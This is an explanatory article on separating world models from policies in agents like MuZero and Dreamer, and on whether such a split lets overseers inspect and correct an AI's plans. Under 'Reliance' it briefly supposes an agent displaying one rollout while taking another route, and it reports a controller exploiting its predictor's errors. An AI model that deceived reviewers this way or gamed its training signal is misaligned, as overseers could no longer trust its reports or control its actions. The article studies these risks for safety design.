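# Separating the world model from the policy as an AI alignment design choice

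## The parts of a model-based agent and the case for keeping them apart

A model-based agent is an AI system that chooses its actions using learned predictions of their consequences. The world model, or predictor, takes a situation and a candidate action and predicts what follows. The policy maps what the agent has observed to an action. Engineers can build the two as separate networks and train them separately, train a single network to do both, or choose a design in between. They usually decide based on performance and cost. The choice also matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, because a separate predictor seems to give people something to inspect before the agent acts.

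Existing designs vary widely in how much they separate the world model from the policy. MuZero trains its predictor only for use in search, while Dreamer trains a policy inside a learned simulation. Some recent robots use one network to both predict and act. Scientist AI, a proposal for predictors that answer questions and never act, goes furthest in separating the two.

### States, actions, rewards and values

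An agent might be a robot carrying a parcel through an office building. The *state* s is everything about the building that affects what happens next, such as where the robot is, how the furniture is arranged, and whether a vase on a corridor table is intact. The robot has no direct access to the state. For example, its camera can't see a vase around the corner. At each time step t, the robot receives an *observation* o_t, such as a camera image, with probability p(o_t | s_t), the probability of that observation given the current state. It then takes an *action* a_t, such as rolling forward. The *history* h_t is all the observations and actions so far.

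The *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in the light of that history:

π(a_t | h_t)

If the robot could see the whole state, a policy π(a | s) would be enough. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adds the task g as an input, so that one policy can serve many tasks.

The *world model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action:

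p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The building determines the true probabilities, and a predictor learns to approximate them. To train one, engineers record many examples of a history, an action and the observation that came next, then adjust the network's weights so that it gives the recorded observations as high a probability as possible. Repeatedly feeding the predictor's output back into it with another action produces a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted situations.

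Camera images contain a lot of data, so many predictors work on a *latent state* z, a vector of numbers in which a network summarises the history. The predictor then estimates p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Zhu warns against confusing z with s, the actual state of the building. The two need not match one to one.

Goals enter through the *reward*, a number r(s) that scores a single situation. (Some formulations score the action as well.) A learned function that does this scoring is a reward model. The *discount*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its size. The *value function* adds everything up:

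V(s) = E[γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …]

In words, the value of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onward, where r₁ is the reward one step ahead, r₂ the reward two steps ahead, and so on. Many textbooks leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides every value by γ and changes no ranking. The same quantity also has a one-step form:

V(s) = E[γ·(r(s′) + V(s′))]

Here s′ is the next state. The value of a state equals the reward plus the value of the next state, discounted by one step, so an agent can learn values from single transitions. Values depend on the world's dynamics, the reward and the policy being followed, so a stored value function contains information about goals as well as about the world.

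The robot's reward is 10 on arrival and 0 everywhere else, with a discount of 0.95 a step. A short route takes 4 steps, but at step 2 the robot passes close to the table and breaks the vase with probability 0.3. A long route takes 8 steps and avoids the vase. The short route has a value of 10 × 0.95⁴ = 8.15 and the long one 10 × 0.95⁸ = 6.63, so the robot takes the short route. Breaking the vase neither delays the robot nor changes its reward, so the 0.3 doesn't affect the calculation. The vase will break on about three trips in ten even if every component works as designed.

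### Three uses of a predictor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, distinguish three ways in which predictions reach decisions.

In planning at decision time, a search procedure called a *planner* runs candidate action sequences through the predictor and picks the one with the best predicted result. The robot's planner would roll out both routes, score them at 8.15 and 6.63, and choose the better one. Planners commonly carry out only the first action, then take a new observation and search again, which keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. Control engineers call this model predictive control. The agent keeps using the predictor for as long as it acts.

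Engineers can also use the predictor to train the policy. The policy acts inside rollouts, a reward model or some other scorer rates the predicted situations, and a learning algorithm strengthens the actions that led to high total scores. The robot can practice thousands of deliveries this way without breaking a real vase. Once training ends, the engineers may leave the predictor out of the finished robot. Wang and colleagues point out that such a policy can still retain biases it learned from imagined experience. The robot would turn into the short corridor out of habit, without predicting what would follow.

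The predictor's remaining use is testing, where it simulates what a finished policy would do, without picking actions or training anything. An accurate predictor that ran the robot's policy through 1,000 rollouts would show about 300 broken vases before the first real trip. According to Wang and colleagues, how much such a test proves depends on whether the predictor is sufficiently independent of the policy and whether the simulated conditions cover the ones the agent will meet. If the predictor and policy share weights or training data, they can make the same mistake.

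### Where the idea comes from

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik described this arrangement before the field of AI existed. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), he wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. His example was an engineer who can test bridge designs in thought instead of building each one and sending a train over it. Early AI researchers wrote such models by hand but could not scale them up, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected them, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. In 1990, Richard Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, which learned its world model from experience. The policy, the value function and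 the world model each had their own learning process, and the same update rules ran on real steps and on hypothetical steps drawn from the model. Sutton tested Dyna in a maze of 6 by 9 squares. With 100 hypothetical steps for each real one, it generally found and followed the best path by its fourth trip. Dyna's world model returned a reward along with the next state, so even this early separation left part of the goal inside the predictor.

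In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) revived the approach and separated the parts much more cleanly. They built an agent for a car-racing game from three parts. A vision network with about 4.3 million parameters compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network with about 422,000 parameters predicted the next set of 32 numbers from the current set, the action and its own memory. A controller with 867 parameters chose the steering, acceleration and braking. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and trained the vision network on them, then the memory network. They trained the controller last, and only the controller had access to the reward. The agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Later methods loosened the division. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the Dreamer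 line merged vision and memory into one jointly trained model.

In Ha and Schmidhuber's second experiment, training the predictor separately did not stop the controller from exploiting its errors. The task was to dodge fireballs in a version of the game Doom, and this time the controller trained entirely inside the predictor. In early runs it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing, which did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the randomness of the predictions. At the lowest setting, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in simulation and 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. At a higher setting, it survived for 918 in simulation and 1,092 in the real game.

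### The safety case for separation

The best-known advocate of separation is Yann LeCun, a founder of AMI Labs. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) contrasts agents that map a state straight to an action with agents that search for actions by predicting their consequences. In the second design, a task objective scores the predicted outcome, and guardrail objectives impose safety constraints on the predicted states along the way. Both kinds of objective are separate from the predictor. In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which depend on fine-tuning.

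The case for keeping the parts separate begins with the fact that a prediction can turn out to be wrong. If the predictor puts the chance of a broken vase at 0.3, a supervisor can put a plastic vase on the table, send the robot down the short corridor a hundred times, and count how often the vase falls. An action can't be tested this way, because "turn left" is neither true nor false. But a hundred trips in good light reveal little about the corridor at night. Zou (2026) observes in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a model can learn that poor visibility goes along with collisions and still be unable to predict what happens to safety when visibility itself deteriorates.

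Second, before the robot moves, a planner has already produced a list of actions and predicted situations. A reviewer, or a program working for one, can see the broken vase at step 2 of the plan and stop the trip. A policy network on its own outputs an action without predicting its results, so the reviewer may not learn of the problem until the vase breaks.

Finally, the owner can correct the goal. Suppose they add a penalty of 6 for breaking the vase. The short route is now worth 8.15 − 0.3 × 0.95² × 6 = 6.52, which is less than 6.63, so the next search returns the long route. The predictor needs no retraining, because the corridor is as narrow as before. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes doing the same with networks that nobody designed in parts, by finding the search process that training has produced inside the network and pointing it at a new target.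 The essay assumes that such a process exists and that people can find it, whereas a designer who builds the planner and the reward as separate components already knows where both are.

If all three steps hold, people can catch a harmful plan before the agent carries it out, and correct the goal behind it, without interpreting a policy's weights.

### Five conditions

A division on paper comes cheap. Zhu points out that the joint probability of an action and the observation that follows it always splits into two factors:

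p(o_{t+1}, a_t | h_t) = π(a_t | h_t) × p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model, and the equation holds whether they are computed by one network or two. The safety case also depends on five properties of the trained agent, and an agent can have some of them without the others.

*Coverage* means that the predictor represents what overseers care about. A predictor that leaves out vases cannot predict that one will break, so no rollout would trigger a penalty for breakage. Ordinary training can produce this gap. The robot earns 10 whether or not the vase survives, so a latent state that merges the two cases predicts the reward as well as one that distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between sufficiency for the task and sufficiency for safety. Zhu calls a latent state "control sufficient" if an agent that relies on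 it can perform as well as an agent with the full history, and the robot's predictor could meet that standard without representing the vase.

*Neutrality* means that predictions depend on the agent's actions and not on its aims. The forecast for the short corridor should stay at 0.3 whether the agent is rewarded for speed or for intact vases, so p(s′ | s, a, g) = p(s′ | s, a) for every task g. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing predictor is a good example, since it learned from random driving and never received a reward. End-to-end training puts neutrality at risk because all components learn together and the error signal of one changes the weights of the others. A predictor corrected by the reward may become accurate where accuracy increases reward and inaccurate or optimistic elsewhere. This can happen even when the modules are separate. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn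 and reason* describes six modules that can all pass gradients, the signals used to adjust networks, to the modules upstream of them. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested a predictor that also predicts the agent's next action and reward, and so absorbs skills that the controller has learned.

*Reliance* means that an agent's behaviour follows from the predictions that overseers see. A robot could display a rollout of the long route and drive down the short one if a fast policy made the decision and the predictor had no effect on it. Sutton's experiments gave an early hint of this problem. After 1,000 steps in another maze, Sutton blocked the short path and opened a longer one. The version of Dyna with a separately stored policy earned almost no reward from then on, even though its world model kept learning from every real step. A version that chose actions directly from learned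 action values found the new path after about 800 steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that even reliable predictions may fail to shape the decisions of language-model agents as intended.

Even correct forecasts that drive an agent's behaviour are of little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret them. *Readability* means that people can tell, directly or with the help of tools, what the predictor has predicted. Ha and Schmidhuber's predictor outputs numbers, which a decoder network turns back into pictures of the game, and even those pictures sometimes show the wrong number of monsters. In his lecture, LeCun recommends predicting in an abstract representation space, where the model can ignore irrelevant and unpredictable detail, rather than generating images or video. This may well improve planning, but it also means that a rollout could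 include a broken vase without any picture or sentence in which a reviewer would notice it.

*Goal location* means that the agent's goals are in one identifiable component, so editing it changes what the agent pursues. Learned value functions are the obvious threat to this property. In slides from an earlier lecture, LeCun (2022) pairs an immutable "intrinsic cost", which holds the built-in drives, with a trainable critic that predicts the future values of that cost. The critic spares the planner a long search, but it stores a second, learned version of the goal. Suppose the robot's planner looks one step ahead and uses a stored value function for everything after that. The value function rates the first square of the short route at 8.57 and the first square of the long route at 6.98. The owner then adds the penalty of 6 to the reward. The vase is at step 2, beyond the planner's one-step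 lookahead, and both stored values date from before the change, so the robot keeps taking the short route until its value function has learned the new reward.

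## MuZero: a predictor trained only to serve search

MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, has a learned predictor and a planner that searches through its predictions before every move. This structure is close to the design that the safety case favours, but DeepMind's engineers trained the predictor to make the search work and didn't require it to predict what the agent would see. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, presented MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching through future positions and needs the rules of the game to generate them. MuZero learns its own substitute for the rules, so it can also play Atari video games from the screen image.

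### Three functions and a search

The *representation function* h turns the observations so far into a latent state:

z_0 = h(o_1, …, o_t)

The *dynamics function* g takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state:

(r_k, z_k) = g(z_{k−1}, a_k)

Here k counts imagined steps. Together, h and g make up the predictor. The *prediction function* f reads two more things off any latent state, a policy p and a value v:

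(p_k, v_k) = f(z_k)

Researchers call p the *policy prior* because it is a first guess that the search improves. In the delivery robot, h would compress the camera images at the junction, g would predict the result of entering the short corridor, and f would estimate how well the delivery would go from there.

The planner is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree whose nodes are latent states and whose branches are actions. Each simulation starts at the present situation and follows branches until it reaches an action it has not tried. It then calls g once to add the new situation to the tree and f to evaluate it. For a new node l steps deep, the estimated return from the root is

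G = r_1 + γ·r_2 + … + γ^{l−1}·r_l + γ^l·v_l

(MuZero leaves the first reward undiscounted.) The search averages such estimates into a score Q for every branch on the path, and adds one to each branch's visit count N. To decide which branch to follow at a node, it picks the action a with the highest

Q(z, a) + c · P(z, a) · √(Σ_b N(z, b)) / (1 + N(z, a))

P(z, a) is the probability that the policy prior gives to the action, and the sum counts visits to all actions at that node. The factor c equals 1.25 + log((Σ_b N(z, b) + 19,653) / 19,652), which stays between 1.25 and 1.29 in a search of 800 simulations. The first term, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions to which the prior gives a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. After 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari, MuZero draws the action it takes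 in the game according to the visit counts.

The prior strongly influences which futures the search explores. Suppose it gives the short corridor 0.99 and the long one 0.01, and the first simulation goes down the short corridor. After n simulations, all down the short corridor, the second term is 0.99·c·√n / (1 + n) for the short corridor and 0.01·c·√n for the long one. The long corridor's term stays smaller until n reaches 98, and an untried action starts with a Q of 0, so a search of 50 simulations would end without predicting anything about the long corridor. When training on board games, Schrittwieser and colleagues add noise to the prior so that neglected actions get some visits.

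### One loss for every component

To train MuZero, engineers take a stretch of recorded play, encode its first moment with h, and feed the recorded actions into g for K = 5 steps. At each step they compare three predictions with three targets:

loss = Σ_{k=0}^{K} [ℓ_r(u_{t+k}, r_k) + ℓ_v(G_{t+k}, v_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p_k)] + λ‖θ‖²

The reward target u is the reward the agent received. The value target G is the final result in board games. In Atari, G is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after that. The target for the policy prior is π, the share of search visits that each action got. The last term keeps the weights θ small. Because θ includes the weights of all three functions, an error in the predicted policy changes the dynamics function too.

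MuZero uses observations only as inputs during training. No loss term compares a predicted screen with the real one, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". What the predictor learns also depends on the reward. Two robots trained in the same building with different rewards would have different targets in all three loss terms, and could end up with different models of the same corridor.

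MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without knowing the rules, and beat the best previous Atari agent in 42 of 57 games. In Go, its predictor supported searches of up to ten seconds as well as a perfect simulator did, although training had used searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, by contrast, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even when it picked moves from the prior alone.

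Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much search contributes during training and at test time. They ran variants of MuZero on eight tasks and scaled the results so that a random policy scored 0% and the full agent 100%. A variant that looked only one step ahead in training and did not search at test time had a median score of 46.7%. A variant that used full search in training but none at test time had a median of 90.3%. Test-time search mattered a great deal mainly in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. On most of the tasks, then, the trained agent relied little on test-time search, and a supervisor who inspected the search tree would be reading predictions that the agent could perform nearly as well without.

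### Why train a predictor for the task

In the older approach, engineers train the predictor only for accuracy and then give it to a planner. The predictor's objective doesn't include reward, so it is trained on details that don't matter to the task, such as wallpaper, as much as on those that do, such as doorways. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and measured this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 predictors for a cart that has to balance a pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. Predictors that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour tended to lead to more reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of possible situations had no clear relation to reward.

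Lambert and colleagues then took one cart-pole predictor and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights, to find changes that would lower the reward but not the accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the measured accuracy improved slightly. A small error at one critical moment was enough to ruin the plan. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) surveyed attempted remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and reported that predictive accuracy and the quality of actions are often uncorrelated.

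Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the split between learning a representation, learning a model and planning as "potentially problematic", because the agent cannot shape the first two for the benefit of the third. They treat this as a reason to give up separation. Their argument is sound about performance, but the safety case relies on a predictor that would be just as useful to someone with different concerns, and giving up separation removes that property. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a thesis, notes that an agent with a single task can tolerate a predictor that is accurate only around its own behaviour, but that the inaccuracy elsewhere becomes critical when the environment changes.

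### Value equivalence

The theory behind MuZero's approach defines exactly what such a predictor may get wrong. The *Bellman update* for a policy π applies the one-step formula for values to any function v that assigns a number to each state:

(T_π v)(s) = E[γ·(r(s′) + v(s′))]

The policy supplies the action and the real world supplies the next state s′. Write T̃_π for the same calculation done with a model's predictions. The model is *value-equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

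T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

The larger the two sets, the stricter the test. With all policies and all functions, only a perfect model passes. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, introduced a looser standard that needs only a set of policies. A model is *properly value-equivalent* if

Ṽ_π = V_π for every π in Π

so that each policy has the same value in the model as in the world. Grimm and colleagues prove that if this holds for all deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the world.

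Many different models can pass this test, including some that get the environment's dynamics wrong. In a small grid world of four rooms, Grimm and colleagues sampled a properly value-equivalent model and followed the best policy inside it. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, but the errors balanced out and every value was correct. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this kind of model a "task-relevant misspecification".

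The guarantee for MuZero is weaker than the theorem's. Grimm and colleagues show that, for a simplified form of MuZero's loss and assuming that errors in the value function are smooth, the expected loss times a constant is an upper bound on the squared value-equivalence error for the agent's current policy only. A low loss therefore ensures that the predictor is accurate about what the agent already does, but not about alternatives. When Grimm and colleagues added a loss on stored past policies, the median score across the 57 Atari games rose.

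### The merged vase

A value-equivalent model need not track whether the robot's vase is broken. We can split the building's state into x, which covers the robot's position and everything else that affects the delivery, and y, which is either "vase intact" or "vase broken". The reward depends only on x, so V_π(x, y) = V_π(x) for every policy that ignores the vase. Grimm and colleagues prove that a properly value-equivalent model can give such a feature any behaviour. The simplest option is to leave y out, so that the intact and broken cases share one latent state.

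This merged model gives both routes their true values, 8.15 and 6.63, and no test based on rewards would find anything wrong with it.

Then the owner adds the penalty of 6 for breaking the vase. With a complete predictor, the short route's value drops to 6.52, as before, and the robot switches to the long one. The merged model can't provide the 0.3 chance of breakage needed to calculate that value, because after step 2 it produces the same vector whether or not the vase has fallen. Any penalty calculated from that vector is therefore the same in both cases.

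Retraining the reward function on new trips would fix only part of the problem. Suppose the vase is already broken at the start of half the trips, so those trips incur no penalty. The average penalty for passing the table is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.9, and the merged model learns a value of 8.15 − 0.95² × 0.9 = 7.33 for the short route, whether or not the vase is already broken.

| Route and vase | True value before the penalty | Merged model before | True value after the penalty | Merged model after retraining |
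|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, vase intact | 8.15 | 8.15 | 6.52 | 7.33 |
| Short, vase already broken | 8.15 | 8.15 | 8.15 | 7.33 |
| Long | 6.63 | 6.63 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The retrained robot compares 7.33 with 6.63 and keeps driving past the intact vase. To prevent this, engineers would have to think of the vase before training and add the function "1 if the vase is broken, 0 otherwise" to 𝒱. Coverage fails here even though the predictor met its training objective perfectly.

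A predictor that represents the vase can still omit the probabilities of different outcomes. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic and returns one next latent state for each action. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that, under continuity assumptions, a deterministic model can give correct one-step values even in a stochastic environment, because a single predicted state can have the average value of all the possible next states. For example, a 0.3 chance of losing 6 points has the same average value as a certain loss of 1.8 points. The robot's planner needs only that average, but a supervisor would want to know the probability and size of the possible loss.

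Letting the predictor draw random outcomes does not solve this by itself. Voelcker and colleagues show that when engineers train such a predictor by comparing the value of a sampled prediction with the value of what really happened, the expected loss contains an extra term:

expected loss = (error in the average value)² + variance of the predicted values

This leaves out the randomness of the world, which the predictor can't change. Training can shrink the second term by making all the predicted outcomes look equally good, which would hide the rare bad outcomes that a safety check looks for. Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from several samples and subtracting it. They also recommend training the value function with a separate, standard loss. The correction clearly improved performance in simulated humanoid tasks and made less difference in simulated dog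 tasks.

### Tests of MuZero's predictor

MuZero is trained to achieve value equivalence, and in *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether trained agents do achieve it. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three environments, the current state and action fully determine the next state, which is the setting that suits MuZero best. They fed sequences of actions into each agent's predictor, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared the total with the discounted rewards from the real environment.

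The predictors' errors for the agent's own behaviour were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily with the horizon's length, up to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. So the predictors were not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the predictor's error. They also used predictors saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later and better policies, and the errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An early predictor was too inaccurate to identify a good policy that the agent had yet to discover, so a deeper search would not have helped to find it.

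The last experiment tested the predictor in planning. He et al. replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search tree with random rollouts, so that the results would depend on the predictor and not on the value function. They ran the search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior that treated all actions alike. With the uniform prior, search on the learned predictor worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than search on the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, planning improved modestly on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never did better than the prior in Breakout.

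The selection formula explains the difference. The prior imitates the agent's past searches, so it steers simulations toward actions the agent often takes. The predictor is accurate for those actions because they are common in its training data. He et al. tested this in Cart Pole and found smaller errors along paths guided by the prior. The policy and predictor therefore depend on each other. The prior keeps the search where the predictor is reliable, and the search generates the play that next trains them both. The predictor would lose much of its accuracy if an engineer moved it to a planner that favors different actions.

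The value function has the same weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed, even when they swapped the learned predictor for the true simulator. They attribute this to large errors in the value function for actions the agent rarely takes.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) divides the failures of such systems into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only the model's scores within a fixed budget, and all remaining failures are search error. If a planner searches outside the model's training data and chooses a plan that the model overrates, that counts as search error, because a more careful planner could have avoided it. This is a fair way to compare planners, but a supervisor who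 asks what would happen if the robot did something unusual also has to go outside the training data, and can't avoid the error by asking only about what the robot normally does.

### Adding other losses

He and colleagues restrict their conclusions to agents trained with MuZero's original loss. Many later versions add further terms, and these could in principle restore some of the missing coverage. One common addition is a *consistency loss*, which compares the predicted latent state with the one that h computes from the real next observation:

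‖g(z_t, a_t) − sg[h(o_{t+1})]‖²

Here g stands for the latent state it returns, and sg is a stop-gradient, which keeps this error from changing h through the target. Voelcker and colleagues explain that the extra term helps the predictor learn meaningful transitions before the value function is accurate, for instance when rewards are rare. The two losses can also conflict. When transitions are random, the consistency loss pulls the prediction toward the average of the possible next latent states, but the value of that average equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the latent state (plus a constant). The consistency loss also doesn't force h to record whether the vase is broken, because prediction and target still agree perfectly if h gives "intact" and "broken" the same vector.

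A *reconstruction loss* applies more direct pressure by training a decoder to recover the observation from the latent state. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) added one to MuZero in small-board Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a consistency loss in the three Atari games. This did little harm to playing strength. The agents with a decoder were slightly stronger in the board games and scored 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, compared with 3,733 without one, but their Breakout score was 359 instead of 383. Hamrick and colleagues had likewise found that reconstruction made the predictor slightly more accurate without changing how MuZero behaved.

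The errors still grew with the number of imagined steps, and in the Atari games the predictions deteriorated markedly beyond the five steps used in training. Guei and colleagues suggest that MuZero still plays well partly because the search averages over many imagined situations. In Go, some values came out too high and others too low, so their average was much closer to the truth than a single prediction many steps ahead. But searches of several thousand simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Averaging also doesn't help a reviewer who reads one planned path from start to finish, because that reviewer sees each error in full.

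Reconstruction loss also weights objects by their area. A vase of 6 by 6 pixels makes up 0.4% of a 96 by 96 image, so a predictor that omits it incurs almost no extra loss. Guei and colleagues found a similar problem in Breakout, where the player has to keep a small ball in play. They multiplied the reconstruction loss by 25 for the Atari games, but the ball was still missing from the decoded images. The agent kept hitting the ball, so the latent state probably contained some information about it that the decoder had not learned to show.

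## Dreamer: a policy trained inside a learned simulation

Dreamer is a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and collaborators have built since 2019. Its predictor learns mainly from reconstruction, which MuZero does not need. Dreamer also uses its predictor to train a policy, which then acts without the search that MuZero runs before every move.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe the third generation, DreamerV3, in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a curriculum. They call the policy the *actor* and the value function the *critic*. Both train at the same time as the predictor, while the agent is still gathering experience.

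### The recurrent state-space model

DreamerV3's predictor is a *recurrent state-space model*. Its latent state z_t has two parts: a memory m_t, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a code e_t, which describes the current observation. Three networks produce them:

m_t = f(m_{t−1}, e_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

e_t ~ q(e | m_t, o_t)

ê_t ~ p(e | m_t)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". The function f updates the memory with the latest action. The encoder q then computes the code from the memory and the observation, while the dynamics predictor p predicts the code from the memory alone. A rollout contains no observations, so the prediction ê_t replaces e_t. Three more networks use the latent state to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation. The last of these is the decoder.

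Because p gives probabilities, DreamerV3 can represent a risk that MuZero's deterministic predictor can't. As the delivery robot passes the table, p can assign a probability of 0.3 to the code for a broken vase, and about three in ten rollouts will then include a broken vase.

The predictor trains on recorded experience with three losses:

prediction loss = −log p(o_t | z_t) − log p(r_t | z_t) − log p(c_t | z_t)

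dynamics loss = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

representation loss = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

Here c_t records whether the episode continued. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess p is from the encoder's output q, and equals 0 when they agree. The stop-gradient, sg, holds one of them fixed while training changes the other. The dynamics loss trains the guess to match the encoder's output, and the representation loss trains the encoder to match the guess, which makes the codes easier to predict. The total loss is the sum of the first two losses plus 0.1 times the third.

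An encoder can make its codes more predictable by leaving out whatever is hard to predict, such as whether the vase broke. The low weight of 0.1 limits the pressure to do this, and the reconstruction loss penalizes it. *MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a variant of Dreamer without reconstruction, explains that the decoder is meant to make all information about the observations pass through the latent state. As in MuZero, though, a small object contributes little to the reconstruction loss.

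The "max(1, …)" switches a loss off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits of information). Hafner and colleagues use it to prevent the codes from becoming trivial to predict and containing no information. It can also make the predictor overestimate small risks. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether the vase breaks, and the encoder always records the outcome correctly. If the forecast chance of breakage is b, the divergence is −ln b when the vase breaks and −ln(1 − b) when it survives. The correct forecast, 0.3, gives divergences of 1.20 and 0.36. The max raises the second to 1, so the average loss is 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.06. Any forecast between 0.37 and 0.63 keeps both divergences below 1, so its loss is exactly 1. Training would therefore push the forecast up from 0.3 to about 0.37. In a busier scene, other uncertainties lift the total divergence above 1 nat and the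 problem disappears.

### Which errors change the predictor

To train the actor, DreamerV3 lets it choose the actions in rollouts that start from recorded moments and run for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the rewards beyond that horizon. The actor's loss is

−Σ_t { sg[(R_t − v_t) / max(1, S)] · log π(a_t | z_t) + η · H }

R_t is the return of the rollout from step t onward, and v_t is the critic's estimate of that return. S is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of returns. H measures how random the policy is, and its small weight η = 0.0003 keeps the actor exploring.

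Suppose the robot's actor begins by choosing each corridor half the time, so the critic values the junction at (8.15 + 6.63) / 2 = 7.39. On average, a rollout down the short corridor returns 0.76 more than the critic's estimate and one down the long corridor returns 0.76 less, so training makes the actor more likely to choose the short corridor. The stop-gradient treats the predicted return as a constant, so minimizing the actor's loss can change only the probabilities of actions and can't improve the score by altering the predictions.

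The table sets out where each error signal goes.

| Error signal | Weight | Networks it changes | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed observation | 1 | Decoder, encoder, memory | – |
| Predicted reward and continuation | 1 | Their own networks, encoder, memory | – |
| Dynamics loss | 1 | Dynamics predictor, memory | At the encoder's answer for that step |
| Representation loss | 0.1 | Encoder, memory | At the dynamics predictor's guess |
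| Critic on recorded experience | 0.3 | Critic, encoder, memory | – |
| Critic on rollouts | 1 | Critic | Before the predictor |
| Actor on rollouts | 1 | Actor | Before the predictor |

The agent's goal thus influences the predictor in two ways, through the reward prediction and through the critic's loss on recorded experience. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters on 14 tasks by blocking either the reward and value gradients or the reconstruction gradients from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. Engineers who want a neutral predictor could therefore block the gradients that come from the reward and keep most of the predictor's training signal, whereas doing the same with MuZero's original loss would leave almost none.

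Whether the critic's gradient enters the predictor also depends on the configuration. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the critic's loss on recorded data can train the latent state if the code doesn't detach it (apply a stop-gradient). The same documentation says that the presets in the code Dreamer's authors maintain can differ from the published protocol. A reviewer would need to check the code that trained the particular agent.

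Even with a stop-gradient, the actor influences the data the predictor trains on, because it decides where the agent goes. An actor that always takes the short corridor will eventually leave the predictor with few recent examples of the long one.

In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples actions from the actor "without lookahead". A reviewer can still generate rollouts, look at the decoded pictures or probe the latent state for facts that the pictures omit, but the actor does not use those predictions to choose its actions. If the owner corrects the reward by adding the penalty of 6 for breaking the vase, the actor keeps taking the short corridor until the engineers retrain it. They can retrain it inside the predictor, without new trips through the real environment, if the latent state represents the vase. Some versions of Dreamer predict a separate safety cost for this purpose.

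### Dreamer 4's three phases

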